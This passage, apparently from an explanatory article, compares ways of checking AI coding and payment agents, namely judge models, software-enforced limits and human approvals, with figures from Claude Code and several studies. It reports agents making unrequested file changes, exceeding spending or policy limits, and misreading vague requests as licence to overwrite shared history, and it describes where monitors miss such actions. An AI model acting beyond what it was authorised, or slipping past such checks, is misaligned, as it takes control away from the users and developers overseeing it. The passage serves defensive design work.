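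Too many approval requests also tire the people who answer them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions suggests that frequent requests make people less careful.

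### Flagging, grading and blocking

A developer can flag every violation, grade violations by their consequences, or have software block any action that exceeds a countable limit. To compare these options, suppose that 6 of the 10 violations in the example exceed countable limits, such as a payment cap, and the other 4 require judgement. Suppose also that 100 of the remaining actions would be hard to reverse, including 2 of those 4 violations. The judge still catches 60 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable actions, and the software makes no mistakes.

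| Approach | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judge checks every action | 6.0 | 49.5 |
| Software enforces countable limits, judge checks everything else | 8.4 | 49.5 |
| Software enforces countable limits, judge checks only actions that are hard to reverse | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Blocking in software catches more violations but doesn't reduce false alarms, because the judge still examines almost every action. Restricting the judge to actions with serious consequences removes nine-tenths of the false alarms. Claude Code similarly skips the judge for file reads and for edits inside the project folder, since reads change nothing and users can review and undo the edits.

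This selective approach misses harmless violations, which may still be informative. An agent that regularly exceeds a payment limit by $10 may be ignoring the limit altogether. To keep such patterns visible, a developer can log every breach and alert a person only to the serious ones.

Software is the best way to enforce limits that a program can count, as with checkers for text. In *CCTU*, tool calls beyond the limit have no effect, so an agent can attempt an extra call but can't do any damage with it. Many tools lack such protection. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied airline customer service tasks in which the booking tools would carry out changes that company policy forbade. Of the failures it observed, 78 percent were silent and left the final database wrong.

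Instructions alone restrain agents less effectively than enforced limits. Do and colleagues added permission rules to the prompts of two coding agents, but the average rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, rising from 12.8 to 13.0 percent for one and falling from 18.2 to 17.0 percent for the other. Combining relevant rules with narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, reduced the rates to 6.1 and 12.3 percent. The agents still made some unrequested changes because they kept their general file editors, so a restriction has to apply to every tool that can make the same change.

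Hard limits also have a drawback. *APEX* (2026) enforced spending limits on agents that pay for online services. Total spending fell by 27.3 percent, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded, because the system rejected those that would have exceeded the budget. Some of the blocked payments may have been worth making, which is a reason to let a person approve exceptions.

No program can measure how far an action exceeds a vague request. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its check had missed and found that the judge had usually recognised the danger but misread what the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a proposed code change might overwrite the project's shared history, when the request covers only some tidying. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that stating permissions more precisely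 helped.

Detecting a violation is useful only if it leads to a response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Faults usually entered early, and in a third of the runs something detected them, but detection never led to a repair. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. A false alarm therefore usually causes only one retry, so the check can be strict about near misses.
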